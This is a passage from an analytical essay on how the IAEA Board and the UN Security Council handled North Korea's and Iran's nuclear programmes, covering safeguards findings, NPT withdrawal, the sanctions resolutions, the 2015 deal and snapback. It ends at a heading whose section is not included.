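Diplomacy moved to the six-party talks, which began in August 2003 among North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The Board endorsed the talks in March 2005. That September the parties issued a joint statement in which North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear programme in return for economic aid and security guarantees. The Agency had no seat at the talks and no inspectors in the country. Findlay found that between 2002 and 2006 the Director General sent the Board no separate written reports on North Korea, only the annual ones that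 went to all member states.

North Korea launched ballistic missiles in July 2006, and the Council condemned the launches and urged it to return to the talks. On 9 October North Korea announced its first nuclear test. Five days later, three years and eight months after the Board's report, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. This was the Council's first binding measure against North Korea over the nuclear programme. The resolution banned trade in arms and luxury goods, froze the assets of people and organisations linked to the weapons programmes, and forbade further nuclear tests and missile launches. It also demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and accept safeguards.

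China and Russia had opposed earlier measures, arguing that diplomacy needed time. By October 2006 North Korea had stopped attending the talks and ignored the Council's July resolution, and after its nuclear explosion no one could credibly claim that its reactors were only for electricity. China's underlying interests had changed much less. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, describes China's stated fears that harsh sanctions could topple the North Korean government, send hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border, and unify Korea under an ally of the United States. These fears help explain why China accepted sanctions but, by his account, resisted effective ones until 2017.

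The Agency contributed little to this change. It cannot detect nuclear tests, which is the job of the body preparing for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Board discussed the explosion a month later, and the Council gave the inspectors no new task.

The 2003 report quickly put a clear breach before the Council, with the support of almost the whole Board, so no member could later claim the facts were uncertain. But it gave nobody the power to reinstall a camera or secure the fuel rods, and it did not persuade China and Russia that pressure would work. Goldschmidt, who ran the Agency's safeguards department in 2003, argues that the sanctions were too mild and came far too late. He is right about the delay, since the Council had the essential facts in February 2003. It is harder to know whether earlier sanctions would have stopped North Korea from building a bomb, because it controlled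 the rods before the Board met and sanctions would have depended heavily on China to enforce them.

Inspectors returned to North Korea through a negotiated deal, the six-party agreement of February 2007. North Korea invited them back to monitor a shutdown, and in July they confirmed that five facilities had stopped work. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove their seals from the reprocessing plant. It ended all cooperation in April 2009, and the inspectors left on the 16th and have not worked there since.

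### Can a state leave the treaty while breaking it?

Article X of the NPT gives every member the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state must notify the other members and the Security Council and describe those events. The article does not require the state to be in compliance when it leaves, and it gives nobody the power to judge the state's reasons. On a literal reading, North Korea had left the treaty by 10 April 2003 at the latest, regardless of any earlier breaches. The main objection to this reading is that it lets a state use its membership to build up a civilian nuclear programme, hide part of it, and leave when inspectors catch it. Under general treaty law, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. This answers part of the objection, but that responsibility does not oblige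 the state to keep admitting inspectors.

Governments have never settled North Korea's status under the NPT. Neither the NPT's members nor its three depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records) have issued an agreed statement on the question. The IAEA is not a party to the NPT and says it cannot decide which states belong to it.

Whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT affects the IAEA's authority there, because its safeguards agreement with the country depended on NPT membership. When the Board described the agreement as "binding and in force" in February 2003, the three-month notice period for withdrawal had not yet ended by most governments' count. Findlay notes that the Agency continued to treat the agreement as valid afterwards. In September 2025, North Korea's mission in Vienna maintained that the Agency had no legal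 right to interfere with a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. A year later, the European Union told the Board that North Korea must return to compliance with both the treaty and the safeguards agreement (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, 2026). The Security Council's demands don't depend on NPT membership, because resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind North Korea either way.

Most proposals aim to keep safeguards in force after a state withdraws from the NPT. France and Germany suggested this in 2004. At the 2005 NPT review conference, the European Union proposed that all material and equipment a member had developed for peaceful purposes should stay under safeguards after it left. In resolution 1887 (2009), the Council urged exporting countries to attach the same condition to their sales. The resolution was not binding and covered only imported goods and what a state makes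 with them. It would not have covered the reactor that produced North Korea's plutonium, because the country built that reactor itself.

Goldschmidt would require a separate agreement for each sensitive facility, of an older type that does not lapse when a state leaves the NPT. That would close the legal gap, but North Korea expelled the inspectors from Nyongbyon in December 2002 while an agreement was in force. He also wants the Council to declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal is a threat to peace, and each permanent member to pledge not to cast the only veto against sanctions. The pledge would have had little effect in 2003, because China and Russia both objected.

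### Watching from outside

The IAEA now monitors North Korea through satellite images and published material, and it reports every year to its Board and member states. In 2011 it also interviewed Siegfried Hecker, an American scientist whose private group had visited an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but it could not confirm the plant's layout or whether it was working.

In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to investigate violations of its sanctions. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The sanctions remain in force, but the European Union complained to the Board in September 2026 that Russian officials were calling North Korea's denuclearisation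 a "closed issue".

The Agency's annual report of 28 August 2026 illustrates what it can still establish. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, analysts identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images taken during construction with interior photographs that North Korea chose to publish through state media. The photographs showed Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, visiting an enrichment plant in June. The analysts judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The report also described signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January. Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* (2026) reported that the Agency could not tell from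 outside how many cascades were complete or how heavily North Korea was using them.

Estimates of output and weapons are therefore much less certain than the evidence of construction. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies calculated in 2025 that 28 cascades could produce about 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for three or four warheads (cited in Infobae, *Corea del Norte construyó una nueva planta de enriquecimiento de uranio*, 2026). In August 2026 President Donald Trump put the arsenal at 57 warheads, and a day later South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120.

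On 18 November 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September. The extension was "externally complete" by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

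## Iran, 2002 to 2006: from confidential reports to the Security Council

### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, accused Iran at a press conference in Washington of building two secret nuclear plants, at Natanz and Arak, and using front companies to procure the material and equipment (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance*). The accusation, made four months before North Korea cut the seals at Nyongbyon, drew the Agency into another long investigation. Iran had ratified the NPT in 1970 and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

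Several member states had briefed the Agency since the early 1990s on possible undeclared work in Iran, and the United States reportedly told it about the clandestine activities in 2002 before the exiles spoke. By Findlay's account, the Agency could act on the exiles' allegations because they were specific and public. Inspectors could also raise a published accusation with Iran without exposing any government's sources.

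Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, raised the matter in September 2002 with Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Aghazadeh promised to clarify everything and agreed to a visit in October. Iran then delayed the visit with repeated excuses, and ElBaradei went in late February 2003 with Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the safeguards department, and the inspector Olli Heinonen.

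The Iranians admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and that Arak would produce heavy water, which is used in reactors that run on unenriched uranium and are well suited to making plutonium. Inspectors also verified that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, without declaring it. They asked about possible enrichment work at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran.

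Iran argued that building a large enrichment plant at Natanz in secret did not breach its safeguards agreement, because it did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in. The Agency had already asked states to give notice as soon as they planned a facility, and every other state with the relevant arrangements had agreed, but Iran did not agree until later in 2003. Its defence did not cover the hexafluoride, which it should have reported when it arrived.

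### A report that said "breach"

In his first written report to the Board, on 6 June 2003, ElBaradei listed Iran's "failures" to declare material, facilities and activities in time and called them a matter of concern. The United States had been lobbying governors to find Iran in noncompliance at once, as the Board had done with North Korea, and pressed ElBaradei to use the word himself. He declined because the verification was still "work in progress". The Board did not adopt a resolution in June, but its chair issued a summary urging Iran to put right "all safeguards problems".

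In September the Board adopted a resolution asking for "definitive conclusions". John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, took this phrase as code for a report to the Security Council. Findlay found that hardly anyone in Vienna read it that way.

ElBaradei returned to Tehran on 16 October. Hassan Rouhani, the secretary of Iran's national security council, told him that Iran would "turn over a new leaf" and disclose its past and present activities in full. Rouhani was also negotiating with Britain, France and Germany, known as the EU3. In the Tehran Declaration of 21 October, Iran promised to conclude an Additional Protocol and to apply it before ratification. It also promised to suspend enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA". The three governments had not consulted ElBaradei about having the Agency define the suspension, and did not know that he had already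 given the Iranians a stricter definition than theirs, which ruled out feeding hexafluoride into centrifuges.

The report of 10 November 2003 set out what Iran had disclosed under this pressure and included a 14-page technical chronology. By then the undeclared work included conversion (turning uranium into other chemical forms, including hexafluoride), enrichment and small experiments in separating plutonium. According to *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Spies, 2007), this record spanned eighteen years. ElBaradei concluded that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement.

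ElBaradei chose the word "breach" deliberately. His lawyers had advised him that "breach", "failure to comply" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing, and that he could decide which to use and when to report to the Board. But Article XII.C of the Statute requires a report to the Council on "non-compliance", and the United States wanted the Agency's use of that word to trigger one. ElBaradei later wrote that he avoided it so as not to prejudice the Board. He also feared that Iran, if pushed too hard, would follow North Korea out of the NPT. The invasion of Iraq that March, which his inspections and reports had failed to prevent, had affected him deeply.

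The November report caused more anger by stating that there was so far "no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. It then warned that, after so much concealment, the Agency would need time before it could conclude that the programme was entirely peaceful. Findlay thinks that ElBaradei meant "proof" and that the "no evidence" remark was unnecessary. The US governor, Kenneth Brill, read out a statement accusing the Agency of dismissing facts that its own investigation had uncovered. ElBaradei replied that the Agency's objectivity over Iraq had improved its reputation.

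Australia complained in a paper for the November Board meeting that the Secretariat had let politics into a technical judgment. Findlay disagrees, arguing that an official who reports the facts and leaves governments to decide whether to call them noncompliance stays out of a political quarrel. ElBaradei's private motives support Australia's complaint, but the report itself counts in his favour because it gave the governors every fact they needed for a finding of noncompliance. They cited it when they made that finding two years later.

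### What the delay bought

On 26 November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's policy of concealment and cited "failures" and "breaches", but made no finding of noncompliance. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's governor, defends this in his Arms Control Association article as a conscious political decision to endorse the Tehran Declaration, and says almost all governors were content with it. The EU3 had told Iran that if it kept its promises, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation without reporting it to the Security Council.

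Iran signed its Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and began acting as if it were in force. The wider access soon produced results. ElBaradei's February 2004 report criticised Iran for omitting details of its centrifuge research and first mentioned a link to the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology. Inspectors had also found traces of highly enriched uranium at several sites, which Iran said came from abroad. Langenbach, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, noted that by September 2005 the sample analysis tended to support this for most of the traces.

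The suspension was less reliable. In June 2004 the Board deplored Iran's lack of "full, timely, and proactive cooperation", and Iran responded by resuming the manufacture and testing of centrifuges, which broke its arrangement with the EU3. In September the Board said it would decide in November whether further steps were appropriate. One day before ElBaradei circulated his November report, Iran signed the Paris Agreement with the EU3. This time the text carefully defined the suspension to cover making, importing, assembling, installing, testing and running centrifuges. In return, the three governments would not support reporting Iran to the Council. The Board welcomed the agreement and again put off a finding, over American objections.

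The agreement also led the Agency to put less in writing. In the first half of 2005, for the first time in two years, the Board received no written report on Iran. Goldschmidt instead briefed governors orally in March and June, apparently to avoid disturbing the talks. During this period Iran allowed inspectors one restricted visit to Parchin, a military base where they wanted to check for weapons-related work, and refused a second.

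Critics of the delay can point out that Iran made large promises in October 2003 and November 2004, shortly before the Board was due to judge it, and withdrew some of them in between. The Paris Agreement explicitly made not reporting Iran to the Council part of the bargain. Other governments could see that a state caught in a serious breach might negotiate over whether the Board would act on it. An international commission on nuclear disarmament said in 2009 that the delay "of nearly three years" had put the Agency's credibility at risk. Jenkins answers that the Board acted less than two years after the November 2003 meeting. His dates are right, but other states would have drawn the same conclusion from a shorter delay.

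The better argument for waiting is that a report in 2003 would probably have stalled in the Security Council, and the inspectors would probably have lost their wider access two years earlier than they did. The Council received the North Korean case in February 2003 and could not agree on a course of action. Russia and China still opposed reporting Iran in September 2005. Bolton wrote in his memoirs that he had little confidence in the Council and wanted to "check the IAEA/UN box" before considering other measures. The delay gave the inspectors time to use their wider access, and Iran kept its enrichment work largely frozen for about nine months after the Paris Agreement.

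The Board might have gained the access and still put the breach on record if it had found Iran in noncompliance in November 2003 but postponed the report to the Council, as it eventually did in 2005. The Europeans would still have had something to negotiate over. But Findlay describes bitter debates in this period over whether a finding would automatically trigger a report. Iran believed that its cooperation would keep it away from the Council, so it is hard to know whether it would still have accepted the Additional Protocol after a formal finding.

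### The finding of September 2005

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005. On 1 August Iran told the Agency that it would resume uranium conversion at its Isfahan plant. It complained of "prolonged and fruitless negotiations" and argued that conversion did not count as enrichment under the Agency's original definition. Four days later the EU3 delivered their proposal for a long-term settlement. They regarded the restart as a breach of the Paris Agreement and ended the talks. On 11 August the Board unanimously called on Iran to restore the suspension, but Iran did not do so.

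In September the EU3 proposed a resolution to report Iran to the Council immediately. Russia and China objected, arguing that the Agency could resolve the case itself. *IAEA refers Iran to Security Council*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn whose headline overstated the Board's decision, noted that China needed Iranian energy and that both governments feared an international crisis. The EU3 dropped the immediate report to the Council from the draft but kept the finding of noncompliance.

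The Board adopted the new text on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), found that Iran's failures and breaches "constitute non compliance in the context of Article XII.C" of the Statute. It also found that Iran's concealment, the nature of its activities and the resulting lack of confidence in its peaceful purposes raised questions "within the competence of the Security Council", the wording of Article III.B.4. The Board thereby invoked both of its duties to go to the Council, but set no date for doing so. It left for a later decision "the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C" and of the notification under Article III.B.4.

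The resolution based its finding of noncompliance on the breaches in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, and it called Iran's suspension of enrichment a "voluntary, non legally binding" measure. It does not support the account in Security Council Report (2006), an organisation in New York that follows the Council's work, which described the noncompliance as essentially Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and ratify the Additional Protocol. The restart at Isfahan explains why the Board acted when it did, but it was not the breach. The Board was open to criticism because it had found Iran at fault for old failures soon after Iran did something that its safeguards agreement allowed.

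Spies, who worked for the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American advocacy group, went further and argued that Iran's breaches did not meet the legal criteria for a report to the Council. The resolution gives him some support, because it acknowledged "good progress" in correcting the breaches and asked Iran for several things that its agreement did not require. But Article XII.C makes no exception for breaches that a state has begun to correct. The Agency also said it still could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and Article III.B.4 gave the Board a separate ground for reporting Iran that did not require a continuing breach.

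### How the Non-Aligned governments split

Iran belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that had usually been sympathetic to its case. The group had called for the Board to close the file in 2004. In September 2005, by Langenbach's count, five of the group's members on the Board voted for the finding (Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore), eight abstained and Venezuela cast the only vote against. India's vote upset the Iranians most, because they had counted on India to oppose the European draft. Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa abstained, although Iran had courted all of them.

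Jenkins suspects that the majority would have been larger if ElBaradei had not argued privately against a finding. Findlay doubts this and thinks solidarity within the movement and Iran's own diplomacy probably mattered more. The movement's members had reason to be uneasy about the precedent, because many wanted civilian nuclear programmes of their own and the resolution asked Iran to give up, at least temporarily, a technology that the NPT allows its parties to develop. By abstaining, a government could avoid both defending Iran's concealment and endorsing that request.

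Four days later, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) cited the split as a sign that there was no international consensus. Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, called the resolution "illegal, illogical and politically motivated". Officials threatened to stop applying the Additional Protocol, and even to leave the NPT, if the Board reported Iran to the Council. By 19 October Iran had banned imports from several countries that had voted for the resolution.

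Iran was more cooperative with the inspectors. In October it handed over documents, allowed more access at Parchin and let inspectors interview a senior nuclear official. The Agency learned of a 1987 offer to supply centrifuge parts and saw a 15-page document on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres, which are components of nuclear weapons. So the threat of a report still had some effect before it was carried out, although the cooperation also produced evidence that weakened Iran's position.

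### Winning over Russia and China

The Board could have reported Iran in November 2005, but it held off again because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a jointly owned plant on Russian soil. This would have given Iran fuel without enrichment at home. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, in Arms Control Today, explained that the Americans and Europeans supported the offer partly because they hoped Russia and China would back a report if the offer failed.

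Iran did not accept the offer in time. On 3 January 2006 it told the Agency that it would resume centrifuge research, and about a week later it removed seals at Natanz and two other sites while inspectors watched. The EU3 said the talks had reached an impasse and asked for a special meeting of the Board.

At the end of January the EU3, the United States, Russia and China reached a compromise in London. The Board would report Iran now, but the Council would take no action until after the Board's regular meeting in March. Russia and China dropped their opposition to a report in exchange for the delay, which gave Russia more than a month to keep negotiating. Their support mattered to the western governments because either country could have vetoed any Council action that followed.

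The Board voted on 4 February, by 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted in favour. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Neither Cuba nor Syria had been on the Board in September, so the totals changed partly because the membership had. In a statement that day, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice answered Iran's complaint about the September vote by pointing to a strong majority "representing all regions of the world" (Rice (2006), in *IAEA Board Resolution on Iran*).

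In resolution GOV/2006/14, the Board approached the Council indirectly, through ElBaradei (IAEA, 2006). It asked him to inform the Council of the steps the Board required of Iran, including renewed suspension and ratification of the Additional Protocol, and to send the Council every Agency report and resolution on the case. He was also to send his next report to the Board and any resolution the governors adopted in March. ElBaradei wrote on the day the Board adopted the resolution, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) passed the documents on.

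Findlay points out that the February resolution neither used the word "non-compliance" nor cited Article XII.C. The Board had split the Statute's procedure between two resolutions. The one in September found non-compliance but did not report it to the Security Council, and the one in February reported the case without repeating the finding. This made each vote easier to win, because governments could condemn Iran's record in September without sending the case to the Council, and Russia and China could send it there in February without endorsing the earlier language, on which they had abstained. The split also gave Iran a last opportunity between the votes, which Jenkins describes as deliberate pressure. He notes that in every other case the report followed within days of the finding.

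This arrangement made the legal basis less clear, because readers of the February text need the earlier one to work out which breach was being reported to the Council. But it let the Board keep dealing with the case while the Council waited, and it secured the votes of the two governments most likely to block action later. Given what happened to the report on North Korea, those votes were worth some loss of clarity.

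### What reached the press, and what came from intelligence

Most of the Iran file became public by official decision. At the suggestion of the United States, the Board agreed from the outset to release the Director General's reports. The first page of the IAEA resolution of September 2005 is marked "For official use only", with a note that the Board lifted the restriction on the day of the vote. A copy went to the Danish parliament's foreign policy committee.

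Other material became public while governments were still negotiating. Iran's news agency published the IAEA's *Draft resolution on the implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement* of February 2006, and RFE/RL carried what appears to be the same draft. According to Dawn, diplomats told reporters on the eve of the September vote that the Iranian delegation had shown ElBaradei and some governors two unsigned letters threatening retaliation. Some 250 journalists were waiting at the Agency's headquarters by the time the Board met in February (IAEA, 2006).

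Publicity made it harder for governors to say later that they had not known the facts. It also gave Iran an audience for its own account. In March 2004 Iran issued a commentary on one of ElBaradei's reports, and the Secretariat felt obliged to publish a rebuttal. Cautious phrases in a report could now become headlines, which contributed to the dispute over "no evidence" in November 2003.

The Agency did not publish the intelligence behind its questions in the same way. From 2004 its reports raised suspicions about weapons work, which accounting for nuclear material cannot settle. They referred to a small uranium conversion project known as Green Salt, tests of high explosives and the design of a missile re-entry vehicle, which carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Iran had also razed the Lavisan site, where some of the suspected work took place. Findlay traces the "Possible Military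 Dimensions" section, which appeared in the Agency's reports from 2008, to information from several member states, including the contents of a laptop.

Iran argued that the Agency's mandate covered only nuclear material. Findlay replies that the Agency had already examined weapons work in Iraq and South Africa, and that no other international body could do it. Both positions have some basis. Safeguards agreements require the Agency to detect diversion to nuclear explosives, which is hard to do if inspectors may not ask about explosives. But ElBaradei told the Board in September 2005 that the Agency's legal authority to investigate possible weapons-related activity was "limited".

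The September finding was based on breaches that inspectors had established and Iran had mostly disclosed, not on this intelligence, so Iran could not dismiss it as the work of foreign spies. The intelligence mattered more in February. In meetings in late January, Heinonen, who now ran the safeguards department, questioned the Iranians about Green Salt, and they denied that the project existed. He gave the Board his evidence of a possible weapons dimension on 31 January, four days before it voted.

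### Iran ends the wider inspections

On 2 February Ali Larijani, who had succeeded Rouhani at the national security council, had warned the Board by letter that Iran would suspend all voluntary cooperation if the Board took the matter to the Council. On 6 February the Agency received a second letter saying that Iran had done so. Iran would no longer act as if the Additional Protocol were in force, and it asked the Agency to remove by the middle of the month any seals and cameras that the safeguards agreement did not require. The Agency removed them on 12 February.

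Iran was within its rights to stop applying the Additional Protocol. It had signed the protocol, but its parliament had never ratified it, so the inspectors' wider access had depended on a political promise since 2003. Iran did not leave the NPT or the Agency, despite its earlier threats. Inspectors kept their access to declared nuclear material under the 1974 agreement, so the break was much smaller than North Korea's in 2003.

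Iran also moved ahead with enrichment. On 11 February it fed uranium hexafluoride into a single centrifuge, and on 15 February into ten linked together. Kerr's chronology shows that the report did not start this work, since Iran had announced it on 3 January and the removal of seals had prompted the special meeting. By contrast, Iran had threatened to end the Additional Protocol inspections if the Board reported it to the Security Council, and it did so within two days of the vote.

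By involving the Council, the Board lost the access that had revealed much of what it knew about Iran's past work. Inspectors could still measure the uranium that went into the centrifuges at Natanz, but they no longer had a right to visit the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts or to follow up suspicions at sites Iran had not declared.

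## Iran under Security Council resolutions, 2006 to 2018

### A voluntary suspension becomes binding

The Security Council took no action on Iran until the Board's March meeting was over, as the governments had agreed in London. Its members then argued for several weeks over a first response. On 29 March 2006 the Council's president read out a statement that called on Iran to suspend enrichment again and asked ElBaradei to report on its compliance within 30 days. Kerr, in *UN Urges Iran to Halt Enrichment*, noted that the statement was not legally binding and suggested no specific action by the Council. The Council's response to North Korea in 1993 had begun in much the same way, but on Iran it went further within four months.

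In June Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, brought Iran an offer from the EU3, the United States, Russia and China. They would support new light-water reactors, guarantee nuclear fuel and expand trade if Iran first suspended enrichment. Iran asked for more time to reply. On 31 July the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, giving Iran one month to comply. It acted under Article 40 of Chapter VII, which covers provisional measures, "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA".

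The Board could not have made the suspension mandatory. In September 2005 the governors had described it as voluntary, and Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to enrich uranium under inspection. After resolution 1696, Iran was defying the Security Council whenever it ran a centrifuge, even with inspectors present. Iran's representative called the demand unlawful and argued that the Council was acting only because Iran had reopened safeguarded plants, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006). He had a point, since the Council was now forbidding an activity that the NPT permits. But Chapter VII allows the Council to demand more than a treaty does, and the Agency still could not say whether Iran had undeclared material.

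Qatar cast the only vote against the resolution. War had broken out in Lebanon that month, and Qatar's ambassador argued that waiting a few more days would do no harm when his region was "inflamed". Russia and China voted in favour after weeks of bargaining that had weakened the European draft, as PBS News Hour's *U.N. Sets Deadline for Iran to Stop Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reported. The resolution threatened sanctions but required a further decision to impose them, and Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, stressed that it ruled out military force. In August, Iran offered to negotiate but did not offer to suspend enrichment by the deadline.

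### Four rounds of sanctions

On 23 December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, its first sanctions on Iran. The sanctions came less than eleven months after the Board's report, compared with three years and eight months for North Korea. The resolution banned the supply of listed nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of named people and companies. It also extended the suspension to heavy-water projects, including the reactor at Arak. It exempted equipment for light-water reactors, which mattered to Russia because it was building one for Iran at Bushehr.

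To repair the damage to inspections, the Council also decided that Iran "shall provide such access and cooperation as the IAEA requests" to verify the suspension and settle the open questions. On paper, this gave inspectors a stronger claim than the safeguards agreement did, since ElBaradei had said his authority to investigate weapons work was limited. But the Council only "called upon" Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, and Iran rejected the whole resolution.

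China described the sanctions as "limited and reversible" in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). The Council would suspend them while Iran suspended enrichment, and end them once Iran met all the Council's demands. It asked ElBaradei to report on Iran's conduct within 60 days, and would use his report to decide whether to lift the measures or add to them.

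ElBaradei reported in February 2007 that Iran had not complied, and on 24 March the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1747. It banned Iranian arms exports, asked governments to show restraint in selling heavy weapons to Iran, and called for an end to new loans except for humanitarian and development purposes. It also froze the assets of Bank Sepah, a large state bank, and of several commanders and companies of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military force. The listed scientists included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA had asked without success to interview. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007), foreign minister Manouchehr Mottaki attended the vote and told the Council that pressure would not change Iranian policy. China insisted that the measures should not affect Iran's ordinary trade and finance.

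Days later, Iran told the Agency that it was returning to the old 180-day notice rule for new plants, although it had agreed in 2003 to give earlier notice. In its next resolution, the Council stated that Iran could not change the 2003 arrangement on its own.

That resolution, 1803, was harder to negotiate because Iran had become more cooperative in another respect. In August 2007 it had agreed a work plan with the Agency to answer questions about its past activities one by one. ElBaradei reported in February 2008 that the answers were consistent with the Agency's findings, although the allegations of weapons studies remained open. Iran declared the matter closed. On 3 March the Council welcomed the progress but added travel bans, more asset freezes, and calls for cargo inspections and closer scrutiny of Iranian banks. Fourteen members voted in favour. Indonesia abstained, arguing that Iran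 was cooperating and that more sanctions would not help, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008). The other members were applying the Council's own test, which was whether Iran had stopped enriching, and answers about the past could not satisfy it.

On 27 September 2008 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1835, which repeated the earlier demands and added no sanctions. Russia had proposed it a few days after its foreign minister pulled out of a meeting on Iran. Indonesia voted for this resolution because it contained no new penalties.

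Resolution 1929, adopted on 9 June 2010, went much further than the others. It banned sales of eight categories of heavy weapons to Iran, prohibited Iranian work on ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads, and set up a panel of experts to watch for violations. It required governments to seize any prohibited cargo they found, and called on them to block financial services and new Iranian bank branches that they suspected were linked to the nuclear programme.

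Twelve members voted in favour, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained. A few weeks earlier, Brazil and Turkey had persuaded Iran to send some of its low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for fuel for a medical research reactor. DW's *Iran rebuked* (2010) reported that the vote ended the deal, after the United States, France and Russia had raised concerns about it.

All five permanent members voted for all six resolutions. Only elected members, which have no veto, opposed any of them, and opposition was greatest in 2010, when some of those members were defending a rival diplomatic offer. Russia and China had abstained in the Board's vote of September 2005, and western governments won their support in the Council by accepting weaker sanctions and long delays.

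### Enrichment continued

According to widely cited figures from the Agency's reports, Iran went from ten linked centrifuges in February 2006 to about 3,000 in November 2007. In early 2009 it had about 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, counted as hexafluoride, roughly enough for one weapon if enriched further. By May 2010, shortly before resolution 1929, the stock had grown to about 2,400 kilograms, and Iran had begun enriching a smaller quantity to 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade. In November 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, though many were not running, and more than 7,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

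These figures also explain why the western governments distrusted the Turkish and Brazilian arrangement. It would have removed 1,200 kilograms, which was most of Iran's stock when the Agency first proposed a swap in October 2009 but only about half by May 2010.

### The 2015 deal

In 2013 American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman. On 24 November that year Iran and the six governments signed an interim agreement under which Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent, diluted part of its stock and halted construction at Arak in return for limited sanctions relief. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. For ten years Iran would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enrich no higher than 3.67 per cent and do no enrichment at Fordow, its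 underground plant near Qom. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, which gave inspectors back the wider access they had lost in February 2006.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran did not have to suspend enrichment, though the Council had demanded this since resolution 1696 and made it the condition for lifting sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The six earlier resolutions lapsed on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA had verified that Iran had carried out its first commitments. Some limits on arms and missiles continued for several years.

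### How snapback works

Western governments did not want to give up sanctions that they had spent four years negotiating. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 dealt with this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

A government that took part in the deal can, after trying to settle the dispute through the deal's own procedure, notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council must then vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no such resolution passes within 30 days, the earlier sanctions return, so any permanent member can bring them back by vetoing the resolution. In September 2025 the resolution received only four of the nine votes it needed and failed without a veto (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects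 bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

The procedure was open only until 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Russia and China made an unusual concession by accepting it, although it could restore only sanctions they had already voted for. Iran accepted the risk in exchange for early sanctions relief.

Snapback brings back all six resolutions at once, so it is a clumsy response to a small breach, and a government that uses it can no longer threaten to. The right to use it also depends on who counts as a participant in the deal. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, after leaving the deal, most Council members held that it no longer had that right.

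### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and began restoring all American sanctions. He called the idea that Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy "a giant fiction". Earlier that year Israel had obtained a large archive of documents from Iran's past weapons programme, which strengthened the case that Iran had lied about that programme. The archive did not show that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and the IAEA was still reporting in February 2019 that Iran was keeping to them. The American withdrawal did not bring back the UN sanctions. Until snapback restored them in September 2025, the main economic pressure on Iran came from the United States, acting outside the Council.

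### Did the Council change Iran's behaviour?

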